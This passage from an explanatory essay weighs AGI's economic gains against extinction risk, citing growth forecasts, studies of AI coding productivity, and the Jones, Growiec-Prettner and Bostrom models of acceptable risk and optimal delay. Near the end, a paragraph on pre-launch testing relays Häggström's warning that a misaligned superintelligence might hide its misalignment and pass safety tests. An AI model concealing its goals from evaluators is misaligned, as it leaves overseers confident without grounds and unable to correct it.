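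Jones adds that weak links could bring harm sooner even while they slow the benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software could still do great damage if someone misused it to hack the financial system.

RAND finds that growth is on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher in a world where AI can replace people entirely than in one where it only assists them, with a median difference of 2.6 points. RAND calls this an upper bound because it assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully. The table shows the cost of a one-year delay, calculated with the formula above after adding ordinary growth of 2% to each forecast where necessary.

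| Forecast | Yearly growth | Consumption lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: AI saves costs on some existing tasks | 2.1–2.2% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Jones and Tonetti: machines improve at the historical rate | 2.5% in 2075 | 0.5% |
| RAND: AI can replace workers entirely | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Jones and Tonetti: all machines improve like computers | 9.6% in 2040 | 6.9% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 21.5% |

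### What AI has changed in software development

Software developers have adopted AI earlier and more widely than most workers, so their industry is a good place to look for weak links. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

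The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Estimates of the average effect from other methods ranged from 14% to 42%, and those from the two strictest methods weren't clearly distinguishable from chance.

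The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewers couldn't keep up, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure could miss faults that are slow to appear.

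The gains were also expensive. Monthly spending on the AI tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for other companies, because this company put no limit on AI spending and had a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

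The effect on app use was weaker still. Developers added more new apps to several of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't rise in any marketplace. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

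Demirer and colleagues attribute the small rise in releases to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Lack of adoption doesn't explain it, because the comparison covers developers who did use AI. The researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, if writing code made up half the cost of releasing software, unlimited free code would increase releases by only 26%.

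This is good evidence that current tools run into weak links, but it can't show how long those links would last after AGI arrived. An AI system that could review code, test it and find customers for it would remove the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues measured. The company in He's study started to hand over its reviewing within months. But software is unusually easy to automate because the whole product exists on computers. A builder or a hospital has many more tasks that even excellent software can't do.

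### Who would get richer?

Total growth doesn't show who receives it. A 7.3% loss also matters more to some people than to others, since an extra dollar does more for someone who can't afford enough food than for a millionaire. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If γ is 1, losing 7.3% of consumption is equally bad for rich and poor people. If γ is 2, the same percentage loss is half as bad for someone who consumes twice as much.

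In the example of 10% growth, the loss after 30 years is about 16 times as large in money as the loss after one year. But with γ at 2, it does only about a sixteenth as much harm, because everyone would be much richer by then. Most of the harm from a delay would therefore fall in the early years, and on people who were still poor.

Someone who lives on $3 a day and whose income grows as fast as the economy would reach $10 a day in 12.6 years at 10% growth, or 13.4 years if AGI came a year late. At 2% growth, it would take 61 years. So a poor person would gain a great deal from fast growth, but would lose much less by waiting a year for it than by never getting it.

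Compensating them would also be cheap. In its first year, the delay would cost this person $88, or 24 cents a day. Replacing that income for a billion people would cost $88 billion, less than a thousandth of what the world produces. If rich countries wouldn't pay that much to help the poor now, we have little reason to assume they would share the gains from AGI.

Workers might not get much of those gains either. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital owners' share of income rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything. If some essential tasks always need people, their share falls to zero because human work becomes the only thing in short supply. The future with the fastest growth, where delay would forgo the most output, is therefore also the one where wages make up the smallest share of income. For example, if an economy's output tripled from 100 to 300 while workers' share fell from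 60% to 10%, their income would fall from 60 to 30.

Most growth models can't settle this question. GATE models everyone as one representative household, so it doesn't distinguish rich from poor. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that AI might concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, whose savings would pay for more AI workers and could speed up growth. In that case, a forecast of high total growth could be right partly because most people were receiving little of it.

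Nordhaus found that inventors captured only about 2% of the value of their inventions, which suggests that most of AI's benefit would reach ordinary people through lower prices. But people mostly paid for those earlier inventions with their wages. If AI took over their jobs and they owned no shares, they would need another source of income to buy much, even at very low prices.

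## How much risk of catastrophe would the benefits justify?

People accept small risks of death for modest rewards whenever they drive to work, so cures and fast growth might be worth some chance of catastrophe. The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how large a chance in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). He imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone and must decide whether to use an AI that would make people much richer but might kill them all. The largest risk of extinction the planner should accept ranges from about 2% to more than 90%, depending mostly on how much people gain from extra wealth and whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

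### Trading growth against extinction

In Jones's simplest model, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI is running, and each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. A planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off permanently. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and if it does, consumption rises by a factor of e^(gT) and stays at that level.

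Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a share g. It also costs δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should therefore keep going until

v = g / δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate don't matter here, because they affect the gain and the loss equally.

Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. American policymakers typically value a life at around $10 million. A 40-year-old might live for another 40 years, which makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones gives for yearly consumption per person. The $10 million figure describes how people treat small risks, not a price at which anyone would sell their life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Applying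 the figure to human extinction is a large extrapolation from these small individual risks.

Jones then sets g at 10%, which is deliberately generous to AI, and δ at 1%, a number he says he made up for illustration. That makes g/δ equal to 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. The value of a year rises as people get richer, because they already have plenty of things and would rather have more time to enjoy them. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value:

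| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 1, v equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so v reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. (American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.) With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% higher than today's.

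If δ is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. When γ is 1, doubling the risk cuts the best period of use from 40 years to zero.

This sudden switch depends on v being 6. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a consumption figure of $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With δ at 2%, a planner would then run the AI for five years and accept a 9.5% risk if γ is 1, or run it for just under a year and accept a risk of about 2% if γ is 2.

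Poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption does more for them. In Jones's model, someone who consumes half the American average and has a γ of 2 values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. Even with δ at 2%, they would want the AI to run for about five years, at a 10% risk of extinction, while the average American would never want it switched on. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggests that poor countries may therefore tolerate more danger than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who build AI may also be more willing to gamble than the average person. But the poor would have reason to take the risk only if they received their share of the growth.

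### Growth that would happen anyway

The simple model assumes that nobody gets richer without AI. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year after the AI is switched off, and spreads the risk over the years the AI is used. When γ is close to 1, the best length of time to use the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which reduces the total risk from 31% to 14%.

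It falls for two reasons. The AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction would destroy a future in which people were going to get richer anyway. With γ at 1, the planner's rule becomes

v = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ,

where g₀ is ordinary growth and ρ is the discount rate. A discount rate of 4% makes the right-hand side 7.5, which v takes 15 years to reach from 6. At a discount rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner never does so at either discount rate. The one-in-three gamble therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the alternative to AI is no growth at all.

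### Why infinite wealth justifies so little risk

Jones's fuller model does include ordinary growth of 2%. Here the planner either launches the AI or gives it up for ever, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the launch. If U₀ is the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value if the launch goes well, the planner should accept any risk below

1 − U₀/U₁.

When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility past a certain ceiling. Jones gives death a utility of zero. With γ at 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year at today's average is worth 6, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7.

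To add up the years, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% because people may die. The ordinary future is then worth 325 years of present consumption, and the future with 10% growth is worth 342. Since 325 is about 95% of 342, the planner should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If consumption became infinite on launch day, the future would be worth 350 and the cutoff would rise only to 7.1%.

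When γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists have mostly used values of γ above 1.

But economists estimate γ from the choices of people with ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how much people would enjoy being 50 times richer. The ceiling could also rise. Houlden relays economist Philip Trammell's argument that someone with unlimited money can live better today than a thousand years ago because there are more things to buy. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7% to about 19%.

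### Longer lives change the answer

Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His exact cutoffs are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
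| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A fourth television adds little to a person's life, but an extra year at the same standard of living is worth about as much as the year before it. To the person who dies, death from cancer is no better than death from AI. With γ at 2, halving the death rate raises the value of the future from 342 years of consumption to 458, so the planner would accept much more risk to get it.

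The cutoffs approach 25% because at a high γ, extra wealth hardly matters and only longer life does. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount on the future from 2% a year to 1.5%, so the ordinary future is worth 1.5/2, or three-quarters, of the future with longer lives. The planner can therefore accept up to a 25% risk of catastrophe. In Jones's later summary, even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% to cut death rates in half.

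Even reducing the death rate by a tenth would raise the cutoff from 4.9% to 9.7%, with γ at 2 and 10% growth. If the death rate halved 15 years after the launch rather than immediately, the cutoff would fall only from 29% to 24%. If ordinary medicine would have halved it 50 years from now anyway, the cutoff would be about 20%. So for anyone with a γ of 2 or more, what AI can do for medicine matters far more than whether growth reaches 10% or 30%.

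Jones finds that caring more about future generations can push the answer either way. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and the planner discounts the future very little, the cutoff with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It would reach zero with no discounting, because the planner would be risking an endless future for a limited gain. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises above 90%. Much of that rise comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed, and doubling lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

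All these cutoffs treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction is worse, and that the cutoffs would then be lower.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get a far more cautious answer. In their preferred case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. Their planner would then accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion of the results give 0.28%.) The cutoff is 45% with γ at 1 and about 0.001% with γ at 2. Jones's model would give a cutoff of about 10% with γ at 1.5, although he assumes much less growth from AI.

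Most of the gap comes from how much each model assumes a year of life is worth. Jones chose his utility function so that a year is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner use a function whose value is zero when consumption is 1, which they describe as the minimum needed to survive. For γ at 1.5, their function implies that

v = 2(√C − 1),

where C is consumption as a multiple of that minimum. They don't state the present value of C, but 47,000 reproduces their cutoffs exactly. That looks like yearly consumption in dollars, in which case a person could survive on one dollar a year. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million. Someone who valued life that highly would hardly dare to cross a road.

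Lowering only v in their preferred case, from 430 to 6, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. A survival minimum of $1,000 a year would make v about 12 and the cutoff about 9%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that realistic risk aversion rules out advanced AI.

Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their calculations. If AI halved a death rate of 1%, the discount rate in their preferred case would fall from 3% to 2.5%, and the cutoff would rise from 0.28% to about 17%. The cutoff would rise this much even if a year of life were valued at $20 million, because anyone who values life so highly also puts a high value on extra years of it.

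They discuss this possibility, but they compare the danger from AI with the far smaller danger of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids and pandemics. That comparison doesn't address Jones's argument, in which the benefit comes from preventing ordinary deaths. They argue more persuasively that the human species can make up for individual deaths by having children but can't recover from extinction, so humanity might rightly be more cautious about extinction than each person is about dying. A planner who agreed would not measure extinction and individual deaths in the same units, and longer lives would justify less risk than Jones calculates.

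Growiec and Prettner also allow for a catastrophe long after the launch. An AI might start with good goals and later develop bad ones, or cause harm nobody foresaw, when people could no longer correct it. If extinction were certain, their planner would launch the AI only if extinction was at least 196 years away. This is the same result as the 0.28% cutoff, since at a 3% discount rate the years after the first 196 make up about 0.28% of the future's value. At a 1% discount rate, extinction would have to be at least 613 years away.

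### Estimates of the actual risk

To use any of these cutoffs, the planner also needs an estimate of the risk. The survey result below comes from Jones's 2025 paper. The other estimates come from Growiec and Prettner, who took the named individuals' estimates from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Who | When | Of what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,500 AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question; means above 10% |
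| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, including about 3 points from AI |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | About 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun | Not given | Catastrophe from AI, variously defined | Below 0.01% |
| Elon Musk | Not given | Same | 10–20% |
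| Dario Amodei | Not given | Same | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Not given | Same | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not given | Same | Above 95% |

If AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%. That is above the Metaculus figure for AI, almost exactly equal to the lower survey median, and half of Ord's estimate. With γ at 3, only the superforecasters' and LeCun's estimates are low enough to justify the launch. If AI also halves the death rate, even the top of Amodei's range is below the cutoff, and only Hinton's and Yudkowsky's estimates are above it. Only LeCun's estimate is below Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of 0.28%.

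These comparisons are rough, partly because the cutoffs assume that people build the AI, while many of the estimates allow for the chance that they never do. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100 and a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by then must put the risk at 5% if it is built, which is enough to cross Jones's cutoff when γ is 2. Some of the estimates also include catastrophes that leave people alive but without control of their future, whereas everyone dies in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner also relay a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic, since forecasters won't lose points for underestimating the risk if humanity dies out.

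An estimate below the cutoff shows only that launching the AI would be better than never launching it. Jones acknowledges that waiting for a safer system could be better still. He says his calculations apply once it is no longer possible to reduce the risk.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Houlden's extension includes a planner who can pause before launching the AI. It assumes that each year of pause lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. At the slower rate, a 13-year pause would cut it from 1% to 0.27%. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and the planner either had a low γ or discounted the future very little. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the program had sometimes settled on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected version found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed, so the original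 results are poor evidence against pausing.

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also compares AI with COVID, which killed about 0.3% of the people it infected and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP.

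The right amount also depends on how well the spending works. Jones's approximation for the best share of GDP to spend each year is

W − 1/(ξT).

W is what people would pay to remove all the risk that money can remove, measured in years of GDP. T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In his main example, the risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it, which makes W 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at ten years, the formula gives 40% of GDP, but it is an approximation that works poorly for such large amounts. The exact answer is 15.8%, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%.

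If W is smaller than 1/(ξT), the best amount is zero, because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges:

| Assumptions | Average best spending | Share of simulations where zero is best |
|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0% and 2%, counting only people alive now | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% |
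| Same risk, with some weight on future generations | 18.4% of GDP | 15.0% |
| Risk between 0% and 10%, counting only people alive now | 20.7% of GDP | 12.8% |

For the United States, 8.1% of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Even if that had since grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it would be less than 0.02% of American GDP. In nearly two-thirds of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP.

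The least certain number is ξ, which represents how much danger a given amount of safety spending removes. Nobody has measured it, and Jones lets it vary from nothing to nearly everything. His formula also assumes that the money can be used immediately, although it takes years to train researchers. These are good reasons to doubt the 8% figure, but they don't justify spending as little as the world did in 2020 unless the danger is tiny or money can do almost nothing to reduce it.

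With γ at 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up even more, 87.5% of consumption every year, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in their example grows by 30% a year, so it would return to today's level within about seven years.

Safety spending doesn't have to slow AI down, so someone who accepts a 25% risk of extinction for the sake of longer lives has the same reason as anyone else to pay for lowering that risk.

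## How long would it be worth waiting for a safer system?

Jones's planner either launches the AI or gives it up forever, but people could also launch it later, after more work on making it safe. Bostrom compares this option to a heart patient who might do well to wait for a better surgeon, and he tries to calculate how long the wait should be.

He counts only people alive now, which is a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. His models define risk as the chance that AI causes human extinction, so they leave out futures in which people survive but lose control.

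### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice like Jones's, but he counts years of life instead of consumption. Without superintelligence, he assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. With it, he uses his figure of 1,400 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

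(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If a successful launch also made life twice as good, so that each year counted double, the 97% limit would rise to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%.

These limits are far above most of Jones's, mainly because Bostrom assumes AI would cut the death rate 35-fold, while Jones assumes it would only halve it. Bostrom also values a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, at least to begin with.

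### Adding the option to wait

Suppose that safety work cuts the risk by a fraction g each year. Bostrom uses the continuous version of this rate, r = −ln(1 − g). Let p0 be the risk of launching today, m0 the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Someone alive today can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

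more years if the launch happens at time t. The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the answer is zero or negative, people should launch immediately. The same rule says to wait until the risk falls to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

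If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% would reach it in about eight months.

If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 9.4 years. In the model, 21% of people now alive die during that time. But the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 50% to 64%, and life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is already below the model's launch threshold of 69%, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. Waiting a year would lower the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and half of them would have lived if the launch had gone ahead, so the expected loss from waiting would be more than twice the expected gain.

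The table shows results from the formula for other rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very fast, because a short wait removes nearly all the danger, or very slow, because more people would die during the wait than the added safety would save. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait in the model is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% to 8% a year. If the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, the optimal choice is to launch immediately.

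Slow progress on safety justifies a long wait only when the starting risk is very high. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but that is the correct figure for a starting risk of 80%, so it looks like a copying error.) If the risk is above 97% and never falls, people should never launch.

### Binder's earlier model

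Bostrom cites a simpler timing model by Binder (2021). It weighs state risk, which is danger that accrues for as long as the world goes without superintelligence, against the step risk of launching it. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, at the same rate as the background danger accrues. If the yearly background danger is a constant λ and the launch risk falls at the rate r, people should launch once the risk drops below

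λ/(λ + r).

This is nearly the same as Bostrom's threshold, but the answer depends on which background danger λ represents. Suppose λ is the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, at 0.1% a year. If safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the AI risk is below 1%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same AI and the same safety work, because his background danger is each person's chance of dying, at 2.5% a year. Which danger to use depends on whose interests should count.

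### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes how the model values the years gained. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| What the model counts | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait |
| Plus a discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
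| Plus life twice as good after AGI | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years favors a longer wait, because most of the years gained would come centuries from now. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If the only choice were to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 44%.

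Making life after AGI twice as good makes the best launch date earlier again. With a large enough improvement, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life. But with a 3% discount rate and the risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify launching immediately only if the risk was below 34%. Above that, a short wait raises people's chances of getting that life more than it lowers them.

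The last row accounts for ten extra years meaning more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom uses the same kind of utility function as Jones, but applies it to years of life and sets γ at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. With that value, doubling a person's lifespan makes it 67% more valuable, so they would need at least a 60% chance of success to accept a gamble that would either double their lifespan or kill them. People also wait longer partly because waiting secures a few years of life even if the launch fails.

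The studies behind this γ concern ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same number applies to lives of 1,400 years. The exact value matters because, in the launch-or-never model without discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the limit only from 97% to 93%, but a γ of 0.9 would lower it to 30%.

Even in the more cautious version, people launch at a high risk of extinction. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch when it reaches 20.6%, and if it falls by 1% a year, they launch at 47.9%.

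### Why hurry to AGI and then pause?

Bostrom argues that safety progress is unlikely to be steady because researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system. He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until someone could deploy AGI, and the second is a deliberate pause before large-scale use. In his model, safety work speeds up greatly at the start of the pause and slows once researchers have solved the easier problems.

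In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. During the pause, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The risk therefore falls by about 30% in the first 3.6 months of the pause and by nearly half in the first 1.3 years.

The table below shows the best plans in this scenario, using the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the γ of 0.26. The launch dates come from Bostrom's results, and the risks follow from his assumed rates of progress.

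| Risk of launching today | Best pause if AGI takes five years | Risk at launch | Best launch date if people can hurry AGI | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 2.5% | 3.6 months from now | 3.5% |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 8% | 1.3 years from now | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 15% | 4.1 years from now | 20% |
| 80% | 3 years | 21% | 8 years from now | 21% |

The right-hand columns give the paper's most direct support for acceleration. In the 20% row, people skip the five-year first phase, build AGI immediately and spend 1.3 years studying it. They launch four years sooner and accept a risk about two percentage points higher. This is the calculation behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

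Hurrying to AGI is good advice only for someone who can count on the pause before launch. The risk in that row would be the full 20% if people rushed to AGI and launched it immediately, but 12% if they took five years and then launched without a pause. The model also assumes that hurrying doesn't itself make the system more dangerous, for example by leading developers to choose a design that is quicker to build but harder to control.

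Bostrom thinks the length of the first phase depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition, and that company leaders or governments may have more control over the pause. He doesn't claim anyone could bring AGI forward to today.

The exact lengths of the pauses mean little. In the eight scenarios where people can't hurry AGI, the model's best policy includes a pause in 44 of the 56 cases, and 32 of those pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed rate of safety progress drops. If Bostrom had assumed that the first burst of progress lasted a year, many of the 3.6-month pauses would probably have been longer. The model gives a good reason to stop waiting when safety progress slows, but it can't predict when that will happen.

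### If death rates change

A pause does less harm if fewer people die during it. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. In the scenario above, the best pause then lengthens from 3.6 months to 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 1.3 years to 6.1 years if it is 50%.

These pauses are still fairly short because, at a 3% discount rate, people value a better life less the longer they have to wait for it, even if they are in no danger of dying. In another scenario, where AGI is already available and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 18 years at a 3% discount rate and 34 years at 1.5%. If near-AGI systems instead made the world dangerous enough to double the death rate, most pauses would stay the same or become shorter.

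Bostrom's ordinary death rate also needs correcting. He chose 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But with 8.2 billion people alive, it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million that actually occur. Most people face a low risk of death for decades and a high one in old age. A constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but far too many deaths in the early years, when the decision whether to wait is made.

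The waiting times get much longer, but the launch-or-never limits don't change, because they depend only on average lifespans. With an actual death rate of about 0.75% a year and the risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk reaches about 6% instead of 18.6%. The eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, and the 9.4-year wait becomes about 20. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. In the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, the 6.7-year wait becomes about 11 years.

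For the two-phase model, the actual death rate lies between Bostrom's usual assumption and his extreme case. In the scenario above, the best pause would therefore be between 3.6 months and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20%, and between 1.3 and 6.1 years for a starting risk of 50%. This weakens the case for a very early launch, but not the case for a pause of limited length.

### A nearly flat peak

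The model's best launch date is often only slightly better than much later ones. With the original death rate and a 20% starting risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives people an average of 1,120 years of life. Launching at the best time, eight months from now, gives them 1,121. Waiting five years gives them 1,094, only 2.4% fewer than the best, and lowers the risk to 12%.

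The same is true when the risk starts at 50%. The best wait, 9.4 years, gives an average of 910 more years of life and leaves a 19% risk of extinction. Waiting 20 years gives about 813 more years, 11% fewer, and leaves a 6% risk. So people who put even a small value on humanity's survival, beyond their own, might choose to wait twice as long.

Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but the flat peak also affects his general conclusion that optimal delays are usually modest. In the model, a modest delay can be best even when a much longer one would be almost as good for people alive now.

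### Launching when the tests look good

People could test the system and decide as they go whether to launch, instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom models this with a planner who considers seven levels of starting risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk of causing extinction, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. The planner updates the risk estimate after each result and then launches or keeps waiting.

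Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the scenario with AGI five years away, it raises the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is already available, it cuts the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner is still better off because good test results allow safe systems to be launched sooner.

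These tests can identify a terrible system but not a moderately dangerous one. A few results can barely distinguish a system with a 10% risk, which passes nine times out of ten, from one with a 20% risk, which passes eight times out of ten. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might hide its misalignment from the people studying it. If it could do so reliably, it would pass as often as a safe system, and the planner would become more confident without good reason. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

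### Would the model approve of killing most people?

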